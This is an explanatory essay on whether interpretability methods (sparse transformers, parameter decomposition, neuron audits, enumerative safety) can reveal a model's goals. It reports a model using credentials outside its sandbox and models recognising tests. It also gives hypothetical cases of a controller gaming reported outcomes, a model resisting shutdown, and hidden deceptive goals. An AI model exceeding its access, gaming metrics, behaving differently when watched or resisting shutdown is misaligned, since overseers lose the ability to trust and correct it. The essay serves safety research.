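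The *Risk Report* argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misalignment, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment, which covers internal evidence of the kind in the Mythos Preview card. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. None of its main claims is that anyone has read a model's goals. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

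Models recognising that they are being tested has since become a more pressing problem. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested the model in November in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine a program. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to the model recognising the tests, as Sonnet 4.5's 0% was.

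An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic had already underestimated test recognition in that earlier model. It adds that the systems judging Claude come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. This objection applies especially to a verbalizer made from the model it describes. The critique accepts that none of this shows Opus 4.8 is unsafe, only that Anthropic stated some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify.

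### A passing state and a standing goal

All these tools read activations, and each activation belongs to one token of one input. A model's goals persist between conversations in its weights, and they appear in activations only when something in the input brings them out. If the builders of Yudkowsky's traffic controller found that it represented accidents at every junction for a month, they would know that it tracked accidents, but not why. Its goal might be to reduce accidents, or it might be to send cars to the right, which accidents interfere with.

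Anthropic makes a similar point about the emotion vectors. The vectors respond to an emotion in any character, including the user or someone in a story, and they reflect the current context and upcoming words more than any lasting state. A reading of "desperate" during a failing task is therefore evidence about that task rather than the model's temperament.

Researchers can get better evidence of a lasting disposition by comparing a model's internal states across many inputs or between two versions of the model. Anthropic ran the same text through Mythos Preview and an earlier version from before the later stages of training, and found that vectors for rigour were more active in the later version. This suggests that training may have made the model more inclined to stop and think, at least on the texts Anthropic tried.

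The best evidence that a standing value can be read comes from a training experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They trained a model to state certain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations also improved, although they had not trained the model on these. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space in those conversations, and removing them undid most of the improvement. So a value can show up as readable words across many contexts and also drive what the model does. But the researchers had chosen the principles and knew which words to look for, as the builders of a designed AI would.

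## Networks trained to be legible

The methods described so far analyze a network after it has been trained. Another option is to change the training so that the network is easier to interpret. This could provide some of the transparency that the planners of designed AI expected, without anyone writing the program by hand.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every neuron connects to thousands of others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers with very few connections, which a team at OpenAI trained on Python code. In these models, as few as one weight in 1,000 is not zero. After each training step, a program keeps the largest weights in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It allows all the weights at first and tightens the limit gradually, usually over the first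 half of training. The idea is that such a network has too few connections to spread one concept over many neurons.

To measure legibility, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The parts of these circuits are much smaller than the attention heads in GPT-2's name circuit. A node is a single neuron, or a single number that a layer reads or writes, and an edge is one nonzero weight.

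The search, called pruning, learns an on-off switch for every node. A node that is off is fixed at its average activation over the training text. The search reduces task error and the number of nodes left on together, to find the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether a circuit was sufficient by freezing everything outside it, and the circuit still did the task. To test whether it was necessary, they froze only the circuit, and performance collapsed. The second test is important because of self-repair, since a network with a backup for the circuit would have kept working.

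Compared with dense models that predict code equally well, the sparse models had circuits with about one-sixteenth as many edges.

### How one network closes a quotation

In Python, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One sparse model picks the matching mark with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely.

Two neurons in the first layer respond to the token that opens the quotation. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects the quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the kind of mark.

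An attention head in a later layer carries this information to the end of the quotation. An attention head gives each earlier token t a key, kₜ, and a value, vₜ, and gives the current token a query, q. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

output = Σ αₜvₜ, where αₜ = exp(q × kₜ) / Σ exp(q × kᵤ)

and the second sum runs over all the tokens u. In this circuit, the first neuron supplies the key, the second supplies the value, and the query is always the same positive number. To illustrate, suppose that q × k is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at 29 other tokens. The opening mark then gets a weight of e⁸/(e⁸ + 29), or about 0.99. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the output is close to +1 or −1. A positive output raises the score for a closing double mark, and a negative output raises the score for a single one.

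The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. In a dense network whose layers pass on 2,000 numbers, one neuron alone would have about 4,000 connections. With so few, a person can list everything that feeds into these components, which helps with demand 4, the requirement to show that nothing else drives behaviour. However, the researchers found that some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

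### A prediction that came true

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This is a poor way to count brackets because the average also depends on the list's length. A nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens has the same average, 0.05, as a flat list with one open bracket in 20.

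Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough nested list would make their model close only one bracket, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also made their own model close two brackets on a flat list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Understanding the mechanism let them find errors on inputs outside the original test, as verification would require.

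The bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers omitted from their account have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They analysed only three tasks by hand, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

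### Circuits that pruning can invent

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on three tasks in English. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two tasks, but the result was weaker on the third.

Drori then tried a nonsense task in which the "right" next word was "is" after a phrase with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Because there are so many combinations of nodes to freeze, the search can assemble a behaviour that the whole network doesn't have.

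In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The whole model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. But many of the pruned circuits failed almost completely on those sentences. An auditor who trusted such a circuit would have been wrong about how the model behaves in new situations.

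Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. He pruned by setting nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. OpenAI's researchers also checked their three published circuits by hand. The criticism therefore weakens the finding about average circuit size more than the account of how the model closes quotations.

### Explaining one weight at a time

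A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the weight may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description can capture when a weight matters across all the kinds of text a model was trained on.

Their program sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. It shows those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the passages have in common. A function f looks at the tokens and returns true wherever it predicts that the weight matters. The program then measures four losses:

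- L₀, with the model intact
- L₁, with the weight removed everywhere
- L₂, with the weight restored only where f is true
- L₃, with the weight restored only where f is false

The score combines two quantities:

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L₃ − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

If a function describes a weight well, restoring the weight where the function is true repairs the damage, and restoring it elsewhere doesn't help. The function's recovery is then near 1 and its inverse near 0. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for at most half the tokens. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the function was true only for the words "import" and "from", and it had a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0.

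These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, but the strictest test supports only 15.0% and 9.6%. The gap between sparse and dense models is still large, and it persisted when the researchers used other language models to write the functions.

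Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation, but only because they count weights of zero, which don't affect the output, as explained. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest have an explanation, more than 99% of all weights count as explained, even though 85% of the nonzero weights are unexplained.

The method also explains only when a weight matters, not what it computes. A function that checks tokens can't easily express an idea such as "this passage refers to a person", let alone "the user has been misled". So some weights may fail the test even though they have a clear role.

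Like a sparse autoencoder's score, this test misses rare effects. If a weight had a very large effect, but only on one token in 10⁸, its average effect would be well below about 10⁻⁶, the level at which the researchers treat their measurements as noise.

### The cost, and a possible way around it

For a model of a given size, setting more of its weights to zero makes it more legible but worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues improved both legibility and prediction by adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, but they had trouble keeping models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

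Computation is the larger obstacle. Gao and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. Drori tested their own version of the code and found that it trained about three times faster, a useful but small gain by comparison. Gao and colleagues expect some further savings, but they think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones.

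In his 2025 Alignment Forum summary of the work, Gao says he hopes eventually to train a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train. If the same multiplier of 100 to 1,000 applied at that scale, a sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A company might be able to afford that once for research, but the resulting model would be years out of date.

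Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate between their activations before each attention or neuron layer. One half of each bridge learns to predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the other half does the reverse. They also switched from one model to the other partway through a calculation and trained the sparse model to keep the final prediction close to the dense model's.

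The researchers tested the bridges by changing the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark from double to single. They translated this change through a bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, which involved choosing between a colon and a new line.

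These experiments steer a four-layer model, so they show that the translated direction affects the output, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit to compute its answer. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest bridging a sparse model to a leading one only for a narrow subject, such as deception or goal-seeking, because covering everything would take too many resources.

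### Splitting up an ordinary network's weights

Parameter decomposition avoids the inefficiency of sparse training by looking for simple parts in the weights of a network already trained in the ordinary way. The largest demonstration so far appears to be *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), mainly from the interpretability company Goodfire. It decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the tables that convert between words and activations.

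The method writes each table of weights, W, as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uᵢvᵢᵀ measures how far the incoming activation extends along the direction vᵢ and adds that much of the direction uᵢ to the output. The last term, Δ, is whatever the other terms leave out, and training is designed to keep it small and unimportant.

A helper network estimates how much each component matters at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the component by

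m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 always stays, while one with g = 0 can be wholly or partly removed. The model's output should hardly change whatever the values of r. An earlier version of the method, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) described in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, chose r at random. The new version also has an adversary, a program that searches for the most damaging values.

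A search that is free to choose which parts to remove can pick parts whose effects happen to cancel out, which may explain Drori's nonsense circuit. Such coincidences no longer help if every combination of supposedly unimportant parts has to be removable.

The decomposition had about 10,000 working components, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. Many were easy to interpret, including some that spanned several attention heads. But with only the important components kept, the model predicted text no better than it had after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition withstood a short search by the adversary, but when the search ran for 160 steps, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable.

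Another drawback is that the helper network is large and nobody has interpreted it. Judging by the dimensions in the paper, it has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. In a forum post announcing the work, the researchers call their approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. That is optimistic, because the method's main test was on a model a thousand times smaller than Chinchilla.

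### Whether a goal would have a small circuit

In a comment on Gao's summary, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since the circuits for "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions" presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

Even on optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in more capable models to produce extremely large circuits, which people might need automated tools to understand. On pessimistic assumptions, capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. The circuit for quotation marks has 41 connections and the one for brackets has hundreds, which isn't encouraging, though two circuits are too few to establish a trend.

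Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that among models trained for interpretability, larger ones separate concepts more cleanly. This is a company's claim about its own approach. Even a model with cleanly separated concepts could combine thousands of them when pursuing a goal.

Parameter decomposition separates components partly by differences in which tokens they matter on. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the Goodfire announcement objected that if a model were dangerously deceptive, the circuits behind its deception might be active much of the time. Someone who appears to be one of the researchers replied that the method can find components that matter on nearly every token, but conceded that many constantly active circuits in the same layer would be hard to tell apart. Sparse autoencoders have the opposite weakness, since they tend to miss directions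 that are almost never active. An auditor would not know in advance whether a goal's circuits would be active constantly or rarely.

### Legible parts and learned aims

Even a completely legible network would differ from a designed AI. Researchers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge, as the blog post that accompanied OpenAI's paper acknowledges. Setting weights to zero limits how many connections a network has but does not determine what those connections do.

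In the small example of the bracket circuit, the trainers wanted correct Python, and the network learned to average brackets, which usually gives the right answer. They could see this because the network was sparse. A legible traffic controller could similarly learn to prefer the right-hand side of the road, and its builders might be able to read that preference in its weights. They would still have to decide whether they had found everything that directs the cars, and then change what training had produced.

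In a short post on kinds of sparsity, Gao calls having to train a new model a downside that his team accepts to get clean circuits. He doesn't present sparse training mainly as a way to build safer models. Bushnaq and colleagues went slightly further towards design by editing their model's weights by hand to change how it predicts words about emotions. They knew which behaviour they wanted to change and could check the result by reading the output. Neither would be true for a goal that nobody had found yet.

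## Whether a complete list of a network's parts would reveal its values

Suppose researchers could read every part of a trained network, either because its training had made it legible or because their tools had improved. They would have a very long list of parts with a description of each. To say anything about the network's values, they would still need to argue from that list to a claim about what the network will do.

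### Ruling out a behaviour with a list

Elhage and colleagues sketched such an argument in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, described making it as the ambitious goal that guided his team's research at Anthropic. Olah wrote that, for safety, people want to make claims like "a model will never lie". Machine learning researchers normally measure a model's average performance on inputs similar to its training data, but "never" also covers the worst case, on inputs unlike any that researchers have tested.

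Formally, the claim is that for every possible input x, the model does not lie in response to x. There are far too many inputs to check one at a time. But the model has a fixed set of features and computes every output from them, so an investigator could go through the features instead. Researchers call this idea enumerative safety. Spelled out, the argument would go roughly like this:

1. To lie, the model needs a feature or circuit of a recognisable kind.
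2. The list contains all the model's features, and so everything its circuits are made of.
3. Nothing on the list, and nothing built from it, is of that kind.
4. Therefore the model never lies.

A complete list of a network's parts is appealing because an investigator who read it would come across even the dangerous features that nobody had thought to look for.

A single entry can show that a model has a dangerous feature, but only a complete list can show that it has none, because any missing entry could be dangerous. This is why Elhage and colleagues connected safety with superposition. In a network without superposition, every feature would be a neuron, so anyone could make the list by going through the neurons. Superposition forces researchers to discover the features first, and the sparse dictionaries built for that purpose have missed many of them.

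The first step is also doubtful. A model that never lies may still have a feature for lying, since it has to interpret novels and news reports in which people lie. So an investigator would have to look for a circuit that uses the concept to deceive someone. Elhage and colleagues hoped to show that certain types of circuit do not exist. Olah called the whole idea vague and highly speculative, and thought there was a significant chance it would not work.

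### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that a complete list of a network's parts may be much easier to make than researchers had thought. Cammarata had helped spread the opposite view. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he co-wrote the 2020 work that described the cat-and-car neuron, and three years later he launched OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically.

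For years, people introduced polysemantic neurons with the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* explained that the neuron happened to acquire two unrelated features and, as far as anyone can tell, isn't responding to something cats and cars have in common.

Cammarata looked again at the grid of images that activate the neuron and asked what single thing they might show. He saw a V shape, common to a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that this took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the network.

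An explanation devised after seeing the images needs to be tested on new ones, and the V-shape explanation does well. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and that rounded shapes suppress it. If the neuron simply stored cats and cars as two unrelated features, that wouldn't explain its response to pool tables. The 2020 description also listed cat legs, which fit the V-shape explanation less obviously.

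Cammarata says the same network, InceptionV1, has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He often finds a neuron easier to understand when he asks for a description of it that uses no nouns for categories of things.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation as an alternative to superposition. A neuron begins by detecting one pattern, then comes to detect related patterns during training, and may go on to detect patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think the neuron was polysemantic.

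The two explanations differ on which meanings should share a neuron. Under superposition, unrelated features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalisation, meanings share a neuron because the network treats them as similar. In a leading language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses, and to some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found that both also corresponded to "pr".

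Other research supports the idea that neurons are useful units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits described in neurons can be as sparse as those described in the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An investigator might therefore trace a computation without training an SAE first. But even when a circuit has few neurons, researchers may not know what each one means.

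On the other side, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, a 2024 paper, applied SAEs to the network's early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features, as superposition predicts. This doesn't settle the question, because SAEs also split coherent concepts, as when Claude 3 Sonnet's single feature for San Francisco was split into eleven. An SAE could likewise split a genuine V-shape detector into one feature for cats and another for cars.

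A network can pack features together in superposition even if every neuron has a single meaning, as the title of the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each layer has 25,600 neurons, and each neuron adds its own direction to a running total of 5,120 numbers. At most 5,120 directions can be at right angles to one another, so if all 25,600 neurons stand for different concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Readable neurons would give investigators a good place to look for features, but would not rule out superposition.

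### What the audits counted

The essay also reports preliminary audits of language models, and Qwen3-32B is the main example. They count "poles" rather than neurons. A ReLU's output is never negative, but a neuron in Qwen3-32B computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate, since the neuron does almost nothing when it is near zero. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another. Each side of zero is a pole, and the audit describes the two separately.

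Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of Qwen3-32B's poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

The essay's other comparison is more dramatic. In 2023, OpenAI's project counted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpreted, and Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. These are the three figures people quote:

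| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% with one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles | About 90% with one main job |

The sample of 500 is large enough. If 70% of it qualifies, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The problem is that the three audits test different things.

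In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron from texts that activated it. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on each token of other texts, and the score measured how well the predictions correlated with the real activity. The 1.7% are the neurons that scored above 0.7. A score of 0.7 means the description accounted for about half the variation in activity (0.7² = 0.49). Head Topics calls this the project's most generous measure. A neuron could have one clear function and still score below 0.7 because GPT-4 described it badly or was poor at predicting numbers.

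The new figures measure whether a neuron or pole has one main function, which is a looser standard than the old prediction test. A neuron can meet the new standard even if nobody can predict its activity very well. The percentages also depend on where Cammarata set his thresholds. A fair comparison would apply the old test to the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons.

Counting poles also makes a network look less polysemantic than counting neurons does. If a neuron is positive on French text and negative on sarcasm, each of its two poles has one job, but the neuron is polysemantic. Even without such cases, the 10% of poles that lack a single main job could belong to as many as 20% of the neurons.

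Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* lists the reasons Cammarata gives for earlier failures, including designs that kept a network's deeper layers from learning well, imperfect tools for visualising neurons, and evaluations in which a plausible but wrong explanation could pass as correct. All three are believable, but the last is also a risk for the new audits.

*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. These seem unrelated until one learns that Italy produces them all. The example is meant to show that inputs that look like a jumble to us can belong together in the network. But an ingenious reader can find a common thread in many lists, and language models are very good at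 this. The Italian explanation becomes convincing only if the neuron also responds to Italian furniture and ignores German sports cars.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audits preliminary. Goodfire has promised a technical companion paper, and no outside group appears to have repeated the audits yet. The company also has a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes the company's business as developing the science and technology to steer how models train, and IBTimes UK reports that investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February. This interest makes outside replication more important, though it is no reason to dismiss an essay in which a researcher argues that his own best-known example was wrong.

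### How other researchers responded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and Cammarata's former boss, wrote that he was very glad to see the work, and an anonymous OpenAI employee thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Evžen Wybitul noticed that OpenAI staff from outside interpretability were celebrating, while people in the field, including Leo Gao, called the essay merely fine.

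Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked to have more than one meaning. Yudkowsky answered with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions.

Nanda's complaint about definitions is difficult to settle without the companion paper. Whether "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning or three depends on the purpose. A scientist studying how networks learn can usefully treat them as one family, but an auditor who wants to know every situation in which the neuron acts needs all three.

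### The entries nobody understands

The simplest objection to using such an audit for enumerative safety is that it is unfinished. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so it has

64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons

and twice as many poles, 3,276,800. If 2% to 4% of the poles are not understood, that is between about 66,000 and 131,000 of them. In GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model, the 30% of neurons without one main meaning would be about 92,000.

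This remainder is better than the one an SAE leaves, because an auditor can name each of these poles, watch when it is active and remove it to see what changes. An SAE's unexplained variance has no identifiable parts to examine in this way. Researchers could work through the poles, starting with those that affect the output most.

A list of neurons also leaves out the attention heads, which control what information moves from one token to another. Qwen3-32B has 4,096 of them, and an auditor who understood every neuron would still need to understand these heads. GPT-2's circuit for choosing a name, for example, consisted of heads.

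### Harmless parts and harmful plans

Even if the list were complete, including the heads, and every description were right, a second problem would remain. Olah raised it in a later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, where he asked how researchers who had split a very large model into understandable pieces could use those pieces to understand the whole.

In a deliberately silly example reported by Hindustan Times, Nanda says that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. The description of either neuron alone would not worry an auditor.

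An ordinary neuron can combine two harmless features and lead to an action that neither feature causes alone. Suppose a and b each equal 1 when their feature is present and 0 when it is absent. A later neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) is active only when both features are present.

In this case the later neuron would be on the list too. An auditor who described it as "pointed objects together with socks" might still miss its importance, but could discover it by looking at what the neuron does next. Cammarata says that larger models learn narrower neurons, and describes one that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. If models have neurons for combinations that specific, a dangerous combination may well have its own neuron and so appear on the list.

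But networks don't need a separate neuron for every combination, so two systems could have the same parts and different goals. In Yudkowsky's traffic controller example, both versions of the controller estimate the number of accidents on a route, A, and the chance that a camera records each accident, c. The honest version needs c because it sends extra patrols to places without cameras. It chooses the route with the lowest A, while the other version chooses the route with the lowest A × c, the number of reported accidents.

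| Route | Accidents a year (A) | Chance of a report (c) | Reported accidents (A × c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| South | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |

The honest controller sends cars north, and the other sends them south, where more people crash and fewer crashes are recorded. An auditor who listed the quantities each controller represents would find accidents, cameras, routes and patrols in both. The controllers differ in how they use these quantities to choose a route. An even smaller change, reversing the sign of one weight, could make the controller prefer routes with more accidents, and every description of what a part detects would stay the same.

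Cammarata wants to study a network's mechanisms and the data that flow between them, not just list its parts, so a fair test of his programme has to include the connections. The difficulty is then the number of possible combinations. A network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 1.3 trillion in Qwen3-32B. Examining one pair a second would take more than 42,000 years, and there are about 7 × 10¹⁷ sets of three.

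A search for dangerous behavior could skip many combinations of neurons, because most neurons are nearly inactive on any given text and many pairs hardly interact. A computer can use the weights to estimate how strongly one neuron directly affects another, but Ameisen and colleagues found that this method also turns up many false connections. The search would also need a definition of "dangerous" that applies to neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as pointed objects and socks.

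Olah hoped that larger structures would make the search manageable. Features often come in families, such as neurons in small language models that detect a given token in a given language. If an auditor could sort 1.6 million neurons into 1,000 families, there would be only about 500,000 pairs of families. Olah compared this with other fields where people rely on a detailed foundation without working at that level every day. Programmers, for example, rarely think about individual machine instructions but can examine them when they need to check something.

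Summarizing neurons by family works for understanding what a network usually does. It is less suited to proving that the network never does something, because the summary leaves out differences between members of a family. If one neuron behaved like the rest of its family except when nobody was monitoring the system, the summary would not show the exception.

### What a description leaves out

The descriptions would also be too incomplete to support the argument. A label such as "V shape" summarises the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, but it gives little information about weak activity, unusual inputs, or the neuron's effect on the rest of the network.

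Labels have misled researchers before. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 guide to the field, describes a dictionary feature that researchers thought meant "God". The label fit the strongest examples, but on closer inspection such a feature might also be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and even on text with no logical connection to religion.

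Cammarata's central claim is that neurons mostly represent one concept and things clustered around it, with small offshoots and some use of low-level activations. This leaves room for weak activity that may not matter in one neuron but adds up across many. If 1,000 neurons are each active at 3% of full strength and push the output in the same direction, their combined effect equals that of 30 similar neurons at full strength. A list of each neuron's main concept would not explain that effect.

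The offshoots matter more for safety. An audit that records only a neuron's main job counts the neuron as understood even if it does something else on rare occasions, but enumerative safety has to cover those occasions. For example, a neuron might mainly detect marking schemes in schoolwork and have an offshoot that detects signs that nobody will check the work. The two are clearly related, so recursive generalisation could produce such a neuron, and the audit would put it in the 90%. Qwen3-32B has about 2.9 million poles in that group. If one in a thousand had an important offshoot that its label omitted, there would be about 2,900 such poles.

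Cammarata recognises part of this problem. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them "more as control flow", the part of a program that determines which instructions run. It is then better for an auditor to ask what a neuron lets through and keeps out than which pictures activate it most. Answering that takes much more than a label, because what a neuron lets through depends on everything else that is active at the time.

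People may lack the concepts they need to describe some parts of a network. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics looking at a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The direction has one precise meaning, but the researcher sees only a loose association. The commenter adds that people would not always recognise even the concepts other people think in. This supports Cammarata's view that many neurons looked polysemantic because the observer lacked the right idea. An auditor who settles for a familiar word could also get the concept slightly wrong, which in the traffic controller could mean confusing accidents with reported accidents.

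### A goal with no part of its own

Enumerative safety assumes that a complete list of a network's parts would include any dangerous goal, but a system can act consistently towards an outcome even if none of its parts represents that outcome.

The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model is a small example. As a side effect of averaging, it tends to leave a bracket off long nested lists, but nothing in the researchers' account of the circuit stands for "leave long lists unclosed".

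A value could arise in the same way. Suppose training often rewarded a model for finishing tasks, sounding confident and avoiding interruptions, and the model learned a separate habit for each. Together, these habits might make it resist being switched off in many situations. An auditor who searched for a "self-preservation" neuron would find at most one that helps the model understand stories about survival. The audited model that recommended chocolate in soup was a milder case, because ordinary cooking features pushed it towards chocolate more strongly than the hidden goal did.

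There is a reasonable argument that the most dangerous goals would have their own dedicated parts in the network. A system that pursues one aim through many unfamiliar situations, making and revising plans, probably has to keep track of that aim, while a set of habits would be more likely to fail outside the conditions that produced it. The constantly active feature for reward-model biases is a possible example of such a part. But the argument applies to systems that plan coherently, not to a model that does harm through habits. It also leaves open how many parts a goal would need and whether people could recognise them.

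Cammarata seems to expect something similar for deception. He calls the word a useful starting point and thinks the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour have a finer structure, which people can discover only by looking. If he is right, an auditor can't rule out deception by checking each part on the list, and will have to work out how the many small parts behave together.

### Whether each explanation constrains the rest

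Cammarata replies to much of this by comparing interpretability to a crossword or jigsaw, in which every piece makes the next one easier to place. A neuron takes its input from earlier parts and passes its output to later ones, so once researchers understand its neighbours, few explanations of it will fit. He therefore thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. With a nearly complete map, an auditor looking for a fuzzy concept such as deception can see what surrounds it instead of having to pick it out from a mass of unexplained neurons.

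Small mistakes in labelling neurons could accumulate. If each label has a 95% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, an explanation that runs through ten neurons has only about a 60% chance of being right at every step (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). But if labels constrain one another, a wrong label should clash with those of neighbouring neurons, and researchers can find and correct it. They can test whether labels constrain one another by hiding some, predicting them from the neighbouring labels, and checking the predictions against what the neurons do.

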